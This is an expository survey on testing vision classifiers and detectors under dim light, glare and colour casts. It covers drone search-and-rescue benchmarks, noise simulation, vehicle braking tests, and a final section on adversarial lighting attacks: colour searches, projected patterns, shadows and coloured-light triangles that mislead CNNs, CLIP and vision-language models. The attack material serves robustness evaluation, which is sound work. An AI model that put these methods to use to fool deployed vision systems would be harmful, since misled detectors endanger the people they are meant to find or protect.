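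A camera on a tripod can photograph a still scene at normal or low brightness, each with or without visible noise, so the noise doesn't have to be simulated. A long exposure gives the clean picture at normal brightness. A short exposure gives a noisy picture, which has the same brightness if the ISO is high and is dark if the ISO is low. Averaging 16 of the dark frames cuts their random noise to a quarter, which approximates a dark, clean picture fairly well.

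An interaction calculated from four accuracies is less certain than any one of them. In this example, its standard error would be about 2.6 points with 1,000 separate pictures in each cell, so an interaction of −12 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 pictures in each cell, the standard error would be 8.3 points, and an interaction of that size could easily arise by chance. Using the same pictures in all four cells usually makes the estimate more precise.

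The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In odds, the classifier starts with 9 right answers for each wrong one. Darkness reduces this to 5.25 and noise to 2.33. If each reduced the odds by the same proportion when the other was present, the combined odds would be 5.25 × 2.33 / 9, or about 1.36, which is an accuracy of 58 per cent. On this scale, the interaction accounts for only 6 of the 12 points. A report should give all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the interaction either way.

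To test for the effect of colour, the tester next converts both the ordinary and the failed pictures to greyscale and compares the accuracy gap before and after. Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent in daylight and 72 per cent under a yellow lamp, and the greyscale versions score 82 and 80. Greyscale lowers the daylight score, because some classes depend on colour, but it shrinks the gap from 18 points to 2, so false colours caused most of the loss of accuracy under the lamp. If the gap had stayed at 18, the tester would look for another cause. A moderate remaining gap is ambiguous, because a coloured lamp also changes which surfaces look light and which look dark. For example, a red coat looks nearly black under a blue lamp and stays nearly black in greyscale.

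The last edit changes only the object's surroundings. The tester outlines each object, by hand or with software, and darkens, brightens or replaces everything outside the outline. If this alone produces the errors, correcting the object's brightness won't prevent them. Cutting along the outline can leave a visible edge that misleads the classifier by itself, so the test needs a control in which the tester cuts out the object and pastes it back into its original background.

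These edits show which changes are sufficient to make the classifier fail. They don't prove that the same changes caused the original failures, since the classifier may misclassify an object seen from an odd angle in any light. If the tester can return to the scene, they can check whether lighting was the cause by leaving the object and camera in place, locking the exposure settings and taking pictures with a lamp alternately on and off. If the label changes with the lamp each time, the light is responsible, because nothing else has changed. Repeating this with auto-exposure on shows whether the camera would have compensated. Moving the lamp to the other side of the object tests whether the direction of the light matters.

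## Testing an object detector in dim light, glare and colour casts

A classifier labels every picture, so all its wrong answers appear in the output. A detector's output also includes its errors when it misnames an object, puts a box in the wrong place or reports an object that isn't there, but not when it misses an object. An operator who watches drone footage at dusk and sees no boxes can't tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped finding people.

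In poor light, detectors seem to fail mainly by missing objects. For people whom a detector found in both the original and the altered picture, Vinaykumar and Kamasani scored how closely the two boxes coincided, with 1 as a perfect match. Across all their alterations of one drone dataset, YOLOv11's recall ranged from 0.89 down to zero, but this score never fell below 0.78, so the boxes for people found in both versions were still roughly in the right place. As they darkened the pictures in three steps, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 to 8 to none.

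Their test has only one class, "person", so it can't show whether the detector misnames objects. With several classes, a tester can separate the types of error by scoring the same output three times. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, and the detector gives 740 of them a box with the right name and enough overlap. If the count rises to 800 when the tester ignores names, the detector misnamed 60 objects. If it rises to 830 when the tester also accepts a very small overlap, the detector misplaced the boxes for 30 more objects and missed the remaining 170. Boxes that match no object are false alarms.

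### The protocol

The tester first chooses a confidence threshold on clean validation images that are separate from the test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They then keep each detector's threshold fixed in every condition. Using a different threshold for each detector is fair because their confidence scores are not on a common scale. The thresholds range from 0.30 for YOLOv11 to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN.

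Frames from one video often look nearly identical, so all frames from the same clip should go into the same set. If they don't, the detector may have trained on close copies of the test images.

The same program should score all the detectors. Software that comes with a detector may apply different rules, and part of the difference between two suppliers' scores can then come from the scoring rules. The program in this test takes the boxes in order of confidence and matches each to a person who has no box yet, if the overlap is at least 0.50. A second box on the same person counts as a false alarm.

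For each condition, the report should give recall and precision at the frozen threshold, mAP, and a confidence interval. To get the interval, the tester randomly draws images from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates the score. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. The tester should draw whole images rather than individual people, because people in the same image share the same light and background.

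This method fails when a detector finds nobody, because every draw then gives zero and the interval has no width. A better upper limit is the highest true recall that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of finding none of n people. This is about 3/n, which is 0.9 per cent for 337 people and 0.3 per cent for 1,097. The true limits are somewhat higher, because people in the same image are not independent cases.

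### Dim light

Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two collections of drone photographs. HERIDAL has 101 test images of wilderness, taken from high altitude and showing 337 people. SARD has 862 frames taken from lower altitude, in which actors play 1,097 lost or injured people. They trained three detectors on unaltered images from each collection: Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLOv11, which does both in one pass; and RT-DETR, which is a transformer.

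The test images lost 1.60, 2.94 or 4.47 stops in the linear-light simulation described earlier.

| Dataset and detector | Recall, clean | −1.60 stops | −2.94 | −4.47 | mAP50, clean | −1.60 stops | −2.94 | −4.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.785 | 0.537 | 0.176 | 0.010 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
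| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.803 | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.896 | 0.546 | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.421 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.928 | 0.247 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

At the strongest setting, no detector found anyone in either collection. Chance in training doesn't explain this, because two more copies of YOLOv11, trained on SARD from different random starting points, also found nobody. At the mildest setting, the three copies had recalls of 0.184, 0.200 and 0.234, so a gap of five points between two detectors could be luck, but Faster R-CNN's lead on SARD is much larger.

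The mAP columns show how much of the loss comes from the threshold. Precision can't exceed 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold. RT-DETR's mAP50 on SARD at −1.60 stops is 0.421, so at some lower threshold it would find at least 42 per cent of the people, compared with 26 per cent at the frozen threshold, but it would also raise more false alarms.

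At −4.47 stops, lowering the threshold would help little. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude from the near-zero mAP that the detections are absent, which is likely but goes slightly beyond the evidence. A detector that found half of the people but reported 49 false boxes for each correct one would also have an average precision of about 0.01. Measuring recall at a very low threshold would show whether the detector still finds people, although nobody could use such output in a search.

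At the mildest setting, Faster R-CNN found 45 per cent of the people in the same HERIDAL pictures where RT-DETR found none, so the images still contain usable information. Some information seems to survive even at the strongest setting, since retraining on darkened copies recovered part of the recall there.

### Darkness or noise

The simulated noise may cause more of the errors than the loss of brightness. At the strongest setting, the read noise has a standard deviation of 0.028. The order of the processing steps suggests that this figure is on the linear scale from 0 to 1. If so, the read noise is nearly three times the signal for the mid-tone pixel in the earlier calculation, which has a linear value of only 0.0098 after this loss of light. At the mildest setting, the signal is about seven times the read noise.

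A real camera might do much better at the same exposure. Feng and Zhou's simulated camera has read noise of only 0.0005 on the same scale, so after the same loss of light it would record that pixel with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9. A small drone sensor is probably noisier than their simulated camera, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

Measurements at real light levels also suggest that the strongest setting in AegisBench combines the brightness of dusk with noise closer to that of a moonless night. Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, built scale models of landscapes and lit them to match five levels of natural night, from a full moon (up to 1 lux) to an overcast, moonless sky (down to 0.0001 lux). In their camera's images, the scene was still stronger than the noise under a crescent moon, and became weaker only at the level of a clear, moonless night.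 They didn't test detectors, and their camera may suit the dark better than a drone's.

The zero is therefore good evidence about dark, very noisy pictures, but weaker evidence about dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave open whether the dimming, the noise or the slight blue shift causes it. The test with four versions of each picture (bright and clean, bright and noisy, dark and clean, dark and noisy) would separate the effect of dimming from that of noise.

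### Real night images and the missing control

To check the simulation, Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real images from VisDrone, another collection of drone images. They chose the darkest images, confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night, and kept the same threshold. The detector found 2 of 759 people.

This result closely matches the simulated one, but darkness may not be the main cause. The VisDrone images show lamp-lit towns, whereas SARD shows open terrain, and the people in the two collections differ in size. A detector trained on SARD could miss most of these people at noon as well. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge that they lack daytime images of the same VisDrone scenes as a control.

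Invented figures show what the control would add. Suppose the detector finds 89 per cent of people in its own daytime test images and 40 per cent in daytime VisDrone images. The new setting would then lower the detection rate by 49 points, and night would remove almost all of the remaining 40. If the detector found only 5 per cent in daytime VisDrone images, we could learn almost nothing about darkness from the night result. The daytime images should match the night ones in place, camera height and the size of people in pixels. Blur from long night exposures doesn't need matching, because it is one of the effects of darkness that the test should measure.

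In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) present ExDark, a set of 7,363 dim photographs with boxes round 23,710 objects in 12 classes. They sorted the photographs into ten lighting conditions, such as twilight, a single visible lamp, or an object in shadow by day. They collected the set because fewer than 2 per cent of the images in the main public datasets were dim. In COCO, the standard collection for training detectors, they counted about 0.2 per cent.

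Loh and Chan compared dark pictures from ExDark with bright ones from COCO, using programs that propose boxes around objects without naming them. One of these programs, Edge Boxes, found 53 per cent of the objects in the dark pictures and 44 per cent in the bright ones. It did worse on the bright pictures because COCO contains many small, partly hidden objects, while most ExDark pictures show whole ones.

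On ExDark, Edge Boxes scored lowest on very dark pictures and, unexpectedly, on night scenes with several bright lights, where clutter and uneven lighting interfere. A test set labelled only "night" would mix these two cases. Edge Boxes relies on hand-written rules and is now obsolete, but ExDark's ten lighting categories are still useful for breaking down a detector's results.

### Glare and colour casts

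Glare can add false alarms as well as misses, so recall alone can understate the damage. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's strongest simulation of sun glinting on water, Faster R-CNN's recall on SARD fell from 0.879 to 0.629. Its false alarms rose from 33 to 655, or from one for every 26 images to roughly three for every four. Precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, so nearly half of the boxes an operator had to check contained no person.

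The simulation scatters clipped white patches over the frame. A low sun in front of the camera has a different effect, as in the earlier excavator example, and can also wash out the whole picture. A site with this problem needs its own photographs of the glare.

For colour, the closest of their alterations is firelight. It raises red, lowers blue and adds an orange haze, so its score mixes the tint with a loss of contrast. Comparing it with their neutral grey smoke separates the two to some extent. Both hazes follow the same formula,

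$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t)$$

where J is the clear picture, A the colour of the haze and t the share of the scene's light that gets through. In the mildest smoke t averages 0.70, and in the middle firelight setting 0.72, so the two are almost equally thick. The table gives recall.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Grey smoke, t = 0.70 | Firelight, t = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.604 |
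| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.779 | 0.368 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.810 | 0.310 |
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.674 | 0.570 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.231 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.668 | 0.386 |

The detectors lose between 4 and 11 points in smoke. In firelit haze of about the same thickness, RT-DETR and YOLOv11 lose a further 28 to 52 points, but Faster R-CNN loses only a further 10 to 21. Most of this extra loss probably comes from the colour, but the firelit haze is also patchier, and no published run applies the tint without the haze.

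The threshold causes some of the misses here. YOLOv11's mAP50 on SARD under this firelight is 0.500, so with a lower threshold it would find at least half of the people instead of 31 per cent. An operator who can't correct the colour could lower the threshold to find more people, but would also get more false alarms.

### Whether one design is safer

The evidence seems mixed on whether to choose a two-stage detector for night work. Faster R-CNN, which has that design, kept more of its recall in dim light than the other two detectors, but it did worse in a second study. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on clean pictures of potholes and speed bumps, then darkened 667 validation pictures to three levels. They call Faster R-CNN the most fragile in nearly every degraded condition and credit RT-DETR's resilience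 to its transformer design. The table shows the share of its clean mAP50 each detector kept, calculated from their scores.

| Detector | Clean mAP50 | Kept at "dusk" (%) | Kept at "night" (%) | Kept at "severe" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.883 | 98 | 69 | 37 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.894 | 97 | 64 | 34 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.881 | 97 | 67 | 30 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.779 | 97 | 70 | 28 |

Faster R-CNN scores about ten points lower than RT-DETR on clean images, which accounts for its low scores at dusk and night. At both of those levels it keeps as large a share of its clean score as RT-DETR does, and it falls behind only at "severe". The two studies therefore conflict only at that level.

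That level also adds a horizontal blur of five pixels, but blur alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The mildest motion blur in AegisBench is about six pixels long on SARD frames, and Faster R-CNN kept 91 per cent of its mAP50 under it, while RT-DETR kept 94 per cent. That gap is far smaller in proportion than the one between 28 and 37 per cent. Blur could still do more harm in a dark, noisy picture than in a bright one.

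The method of darkening is a more likely explanation, because the two tests produce quite different images under the same label, "low light". Eje and colleagues raise the stored values to a power of 1.6 for dusk, 2.8 for night and 4.2 for severe. At night, a mid-tone of 0.50 drops to 0.14, a loss of about four stops, but a light tone of 0.90 drops only to 0.74, a loss of 0.6 stops, and white stays white. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darken every tone by the same number of stops. In the road pictures, noise also shrinks as pixels get darker, whereas the drone pictures have constant read noise, which swamps the darkest areas.

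An early trial by Eje and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. When they simulated dusk with a simple shift of brightness, YOLOv8n's mAP50 fell to 0.056. They rejected that method as unrealistic and used the power curve instead, which gave a score of 0.855. They may well be right, but a tester who changes the method after seeing the scores should support the new one with real photographs taken at dusk.

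Differences in the objects, training and scoring may also contribute. A pothole in a road photograph probably fills more of the frame than a person seen from a drone. Eje and colleagues trained each detector once, gave no confidence intervals, and scored Faster R-CNN with one program and the other three detectors with another. Faster R-CNN's lower score on clean images could reflect weaker training or the separate scoring.

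Even within the drone test, whether RT-DETR or YOLOv11 does better depends on the dataset. At −1.60 stops, RT-DETR is ahead on SARD, but on HERIDAL it detects nobody while YOLOv11 detects 5 per cent of people. These results don't support a general claim that one design is safer in the dark, so a buyer has to compare the trained detectors on pictures from the intended camera.

### Detectors on the standard corruptions

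Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to test detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied them to COCO and to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to make COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The main score averages AP over all corruptions and severities. The relative score divides that average by AP on clean images.

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 fell from an AP of 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO-C, 50 per cent of its original score, and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes-C, 33 per cent of its original score. These figures use the strict version of AP, not mAP50. Michaelis and colleagues attribute the larger loss on Cityscapes-C to the many small objects in street scenes.

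The averages are a poor guide to the effects of lighting, and Michaelis and colleagues show the separate results for brightness and contrast only as curves. However, they observe that a large change in pixel values often does little harm. Noise that alters a few scattered pixels can do far more harm than brightening, which changes every pixel but preserves edges and shapes.

Replacing the ResNet-50 inside Faster R-CNN with a larger network raised the share of its performance on uncorrupted images that it kept on COCO-C from 50 to 57 per cent. Changing the later stages, which propose and label the boxes, left that share at about 50 per cent. The part that extracts features from the image therefore seems to matter more when choosing a detector than whether the detector has one stage or two.

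Newer detectors score higher overall, but they don't keep a much larger share of their score when images are corrupted. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), YOLOv8s falls from 46.1 to 25.5 on COCO-C, keeping 55 per cent of its score, while a Faster R-CNN keeps 47 per cent. The strongest detector in the 2019 comparison, which had a much larger network, kept 65 per cent. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images, and all four lost mAP steadily as severity rose. These results again pool many types of corruption.

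*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports separate results for brightness, from tests of several YOLO versions on darkened and brightened pictures. Brightness changes were among the least harmful alterations on COCO but, along with strong noise, among the most harmful on a smaller dataset made for the study. The paper attributes the difference to COCO's size and variety. A supplier's detector that handles brightness changes well on COCO may therefore handle them less well once the buyer has retrained it on a few thousand pictures from one warehouse.

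Contrast is worth testing in a separate run, even with infrared images, because *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that loss of contrast can hurt detection performance there too.

Michaelis and colleagues also tested a detector in real darkness. They trained Faster R-CNN on daytime pictures from BDD100k, a set of American driving videos, and its AP fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 by night. The day and night pictures come from the same collection, so this comparison is better matched than the one with VisDrone, although traffic and places may still differ. The 28 per cent loss is far from the near-total failure in the drone test, perhaps because headlamps and street lamps light much of a road at night and many of the objects are large. The detector is from 2019, and apparently nobody has repeated the test on this exact split with current detectors.

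### What a test report should state

For detectors in search and rescue, Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose a minimum list that suits most other uses:

- recall in each named condition, at the one threshold that the user will keep;
- a score that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as mAP, beside it;
- the size of the images and of typical objects in pixels, for blur and rain;
- precision in each condition;
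- for any remedy, its effect on all the other conditions and on real images.

Object size matters at night because long exposures blur moving objects. In one test, the strongest motion blur left recall between 0.33 and 0.48 on the SARD dataset but almost zero on HERIDAL, probably because the blur scaled with the frame. It was 16 pixels long on SARD and 100 on HERIDAL, while most of the people in both datasets measured between 32 and 96 pixels. A claim that a detector tolerates "severe blur" therefore can't be interpreted without the blur length and object size in pixels.

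The evidence from night images and noise suggests adding the result of a matched daytime control and either the measured light level in lux or the signal-to-noise ratio of the pictures.

### Night tests of whole vehicles

These scores come from cameras and software alone. An automatic emergency braking system usually combines a camera with radar, and its performance also depends on the headlamps, the software that triggers braking, and the brakes. A car can stop in time even if its camera detector missed the pedestrian in many frames, or hit a pedestrian whom the detector found too late.

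Speed changes how early the detector must succeed. With deceleration a, a car at speed v needs a braking distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 11 metres from 30 miles per hour and 25 metres from 45, not counting any delay in the system. A detector that first finds a dark figure at 20 metres could therefore leave enough room to stop at the lower speed but not at the higher one, even if its recall per frame were the same at both.

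The American standard for these systems, FMVSS 127, requires vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The final rule from the US road-safety agency NHTSA requires compliance by 1 September 2029, or by 1 September 2030 for small manufacturers.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying those dates by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. The existing deadlines apply unless the agency completes the process, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. Some coverage, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, wrongly presents the extension as decided.

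CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency justified the delay by citing preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year struggled at high speed and in low light. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had reached a similar result earlier. Its president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that existing pedestrian systems "weren't performing well in the dark". Recent production cars therefore still have this weakness, but neither statement shows how much of it is due to the camera.

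Buyers can't yet use the government's new-car ratings to compare pedestrian braking. The agency that issues the ratings had planned to add it for the 2026 model year but postponed it to 2027 (Shepardson, 2025).

False alarms also matter on the road, because a vehicle that brakes for nothing can cause a crash. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers told regulators about systems braking for the shadow of an overpass. It also describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks. The drivers' accounts fit the idea that a system can mistake a shadow for an object, but they are not measurements, and the description of the Freightliner complaints doesn't mention light as a cause.

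A tester with access to a vehicle's logs can relate its braking to its detector's output. On a closed track, the tester drives towards a pedestrian dummy at a fixed speed by day and by night. For each run, the tester records the distances at which the camera detector and the radar first report the dummy, and when the brakes engage. If the camera's distance shrinks at night and the radar's doesn't, the light has affected the camera. Flashing emergency lights and reflective clothing can be tested the same way, with paired runs that differ only in whether the lights are on or the dummy wears the clothing. Both are worth testing because a flashing lamp changes the exposure from frame to frame, and a reflective strip can clip to white in the headlamps while the rest of the body stays dark.

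## Testing against deliberately chosen light and colour

In the tests described so far, the tester fixes the light and colour in advance. In a worst-case test, a program or a person with a lamp uses the network's outputs to keep adjusting the light or colour, within set limits, until the network makes a mistake. Security researchers call this an attack, even when the person running it works for the network's owner.

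### The average and the worst case

Let θ stand for the settings of an alteration, such as a hue angle and a brightness factor, Θ for the permitted range of settings, and T_θ(x) for the picture x after the alteration. The loss L is 0 if the network f gives the true label y and 1 if it doesn't. The worst-case loss for one picture is then

$$L_{\max}(x) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),\ y\big)$$

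Worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures for which this maximum is 0, which means that the network is right at every permitted setting. Average accuracy takes the mean over settings as well as pictures, and can be far higher. In this invented example, the network fails on each object under just one lamp:

| | Red lamp | Green lamp | Blue lamp | Yellow lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | wrong | right | right | right |
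| Bicycle | right | wrong | right | right |
| Dog | right | right | wrong | right |
| Chair | right | right | right | wrong |

Average accuracy is 75 per cent, and a warehouse that installs any one of these lamps gets that accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker who can pick a lamp for each object can make the network fail on every object. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether they searched for the worst setting for each picture or a single worst setting for all of them.

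Models can also rank differently on average than in the worst case. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) scores the captions that vision-language models write for pictures with simulated lighting, and lists the scores under "random" and "best". If these labels mean random lighting and the most harmful lighting found, OpenFlamingo loses less than LLaVA-1.5 under random lighting (3.8 points against 9.6) but slightly more under the most harmful lighting (16.3 against 14.9).

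A search that finds no error doesn't prove that none exists, because a longer or better search might find one. The measured accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and it means little without the number of trials.

### Searching for the worst colours

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue of every pixel in a picture by the same angle and the saturation by the same amount. They did not change the value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. They tried up to 1,000 random combinations of shifts on each picture, starting with hue alone and allowing a slightly larger saturation shift after each failure. The accuracy of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent.

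A single random hue shift changed the answer for just over 14 per cent of the pictures. A test with one random hue per picture would therefore have measured accuracy at roughly 80 per cent.

By the 500th trial, this search could shift the saturation by up to half of its full scale, enough to leave many pictures almost grey or garish. Hosseini and Poovendran judged from sample pictures that the objects stayed recognisable, but did not test this with people.

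Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allowed only small changes but let the search combine them far more freely. Their search replaces every colour according to one rule, so two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. It works in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. No colour may move by more than 0.06 along any of the three axes, each scaled from 0 to 1. A penalty for moving similar colours in different directions keeps a smooth sky fairly smooth.

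The rule is a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours with three adjustable numbers for each, or 49,152 in total, compared with two in the hue and saturation search. Random trials would make little progress with so many, so the search uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes in colour would alter the class scores. Computing these requires access to the network's weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

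| ResNet-32 | Unaltered | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary training, all pictures converted to greyscale | 88.3 | 4.1 |
| Training against tiny changes to separate pixels | 84.8 | 50.6 |
| Training against this recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 |

Converting the pictures to greyscale gives almost no protection, so the search doesn't depend on hue. It can change the model's output just by making some tones lighter and others darker.

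Training against tiny changes to individual pixels helped a good deal here. But a network trained this way was only 8.4 per cent accurate in the hue and saturation search, little better than the ordinary network. This training thus seems to protect against small colour changes but not large ones, which fits the test by Kihara and colleagues, where such a network scored poorly under rotated hues.

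### Whether people notice the change

These networks are from 2019 or earlier. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) ran three colour searches against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. People then rated altered and unaltered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Search | Pictures misclassified (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered |
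|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv, which recolours regions from a few colour hints | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF, which gives each region colours typical of its kind | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation search did far less damage in the tests by Fazlija and colleagues than on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because Fazlija's group had selected pictures about which the network was confident. NCF misled the network most often. People found its pictures the least convincing, yet the pictures had the best combined score on a set of automatic image-quality measures, so such a score is a poor substitute for human judges.

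A lighting test can still be valid if people notice the change, because they can see that a room has red light and still recognise a chair in it. The raters judged whether someone had edited the picture, not what it showed, so their ratings can't establish that the objects remained recognisable. Testers could check this by asking people to name the objects.

The tester should also check whether any lamp or camera could produce the altered colours. *ColorFool* (2019) changes the colours of each region within limits based on human colour perception. A wall can plausibly be many colours, for example, but skin or sky only a few. Each region may then look natural on its own, but no single lamp could turn a wall green and leave the person in front of it unchanged. Errors found this way are therefore evidence of how a model handles repainted or retouched scenes, but only weak evidence of how it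 handles coloured light.

### Patterns from a projector

An attacker who uses real light can't set pixel values directly, because the light has to reflect off the object and pass through the camera. The object, the camera or the attacker's lamp may also move during the attack.

Projectors offer the most control. The attacker uses a model of how the projector, the surface and the camera affect the picture to calculate a faint pattern, then shines it on the object. The attack requires a projector with a clear line of sight to the object, test photographs of the scene, and access to the classifier or to others like it.

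In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten objects in seven camera poses: the original, four turned 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and two with the focal length 5 millimetres longer or shorter. They counted an attempt as successful if the classifier gave any wrong label. Patterns designed to mislead ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3 all at once succeeded in 82.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 64.7 per cent for SPAA, a 2022 method that makes a separate pattern for each classifier.

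The pattern was less successful against classifiers that were not used to design it, with success rates of 58.2 per cent for MobileNetV3, 38.6 for ConvNeXt and 29.3 for the Swin transformer. Success also depended on the camera angle. In a separate trial with a teddy bear, Li and colleagues misled a vision transformer in 75 per cent of attempts from the original position, but in at most 20 per cent across several positions. The vision transformer's scores in that trial are all multiples of 20 or 25 per cent, so they probably come from only a few attempts.

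Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, reduced the dependence on angle by designing each pattern for 18 camera positions at once. They tested the patterns from 20 new positions, on five scenes and three classifiers, and the classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9 per cent of cases. When they aimed for one particular wrong label, they got it in 32.0 per cent. The method of Li and colleagues reached 56.9 and 18.8 per cent in the same test.

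The pattern may not have caused all of these errors. Han and colleagues take a classifier's most common answer under plain grey light as the true label and count every other answer as a success, even when the camera angle alone would have changed the answer. Anyone who repeats the test should also photograph the object under plain light from the same 20 positions and report the error rate.

In one scene, the test cameras were 0.63 to 0.75 metres from an envelope and up to 57 degrees to the side. The method had trouble with a dark basketball, which absorbed much of the projected light, and with a potted plant whose leaves hid one another. It also fails if the object moves even slightly, because the pattern lands in the wrong place. The calculation takes 45 to 60 minutes per scene.

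Neither group gives the level of the room light when describing its equipment. This is a serious omission because a projector can only add to the light already there. If the bright parts of a pattern add 50 lux in an office at 500 lux, they raise the linear pixel values by 10 per cent, and a stored mid-tone goes from 128 to about 134. Outdoors on an overcast day, at perhaps 10,000 lux, the same pattern adds half a per cent. With the exposure adjusted to the brighter scene, the mid-tone rises by about 0.3 of a level, and rounding removes most of that.

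### Shadows, lasers and coloured light

A shadow requires only an obstacle between the object and a strong light. The shadow is dark and sharp-edged only if one light source dominates, so it is weaker under overcast skies and in rooms with many lamps. Outdoors, it also moves as the sun crosses the sky at 15 degrees an hour, so an obstacle that causes an error at 10:00 may no longer cause one at 10:30.

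In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of light on the same 300 COCO photographs. They added all the light digitally and tested whether four versions of CLIP chose the correct label for each photograph from 80 options. Their own method searches for the position, size, shape and colour of one small triangle of light. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

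| Light added to the photographs | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Imitation of natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Lighting search from *When Lighting Deceives* | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The shadow lowers these models' accuracy by 3 to 16 points and the triangle lowers it by 62 to 82, although the triangle covers at most about 5 per cent of a square picture. Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly each method searches. Zhao and colleagues allow up to 10,000 candidate triangles per picture, and choosing among them requires the model's confidence in every class.

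A lamp could not project some of those triangles. The search lays the colour over the picture at a transparency of 0.5, presumably by averaging it with the pixels beneath. A dark blue triangle would then darken a white plate, whereas a blue lamp can only add light to it. To test the effect of a lamp, the search should only allow colours that raise the pixel values.

The altered photographs also caused errors in larger models that were not used in the search. On questions about them, the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68 to 24 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45 to 3 per cent for OpenFlamingo. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

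Zhao and colleagues then lit real objects with coloured triangles and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They measured the share of frames that a model misclassified, but published it only for examples in which the attack had worked. They did not report the distance, angle or level of room light. Successive frames of a still object are nearly identical, so a video with a high share of misclassified frames is closer to one successful attack than to a hundred. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest model to mislead in the digital test, yet attacks on it had one of the lower success rates on film, so the digital scores are a poor guide even to which model is most at risk from a real lamp.

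This comparison does not include lasers, although Zhao and colleagues mention a 2021 method that shines a bright laser beam across the scene. A narrow beam can outshine daylight over a small area, so ambient light is less protection against a laser than against a projector. But the attacker has to keep the beam on target, and the spot is usually easy to notice.

### What can be proved

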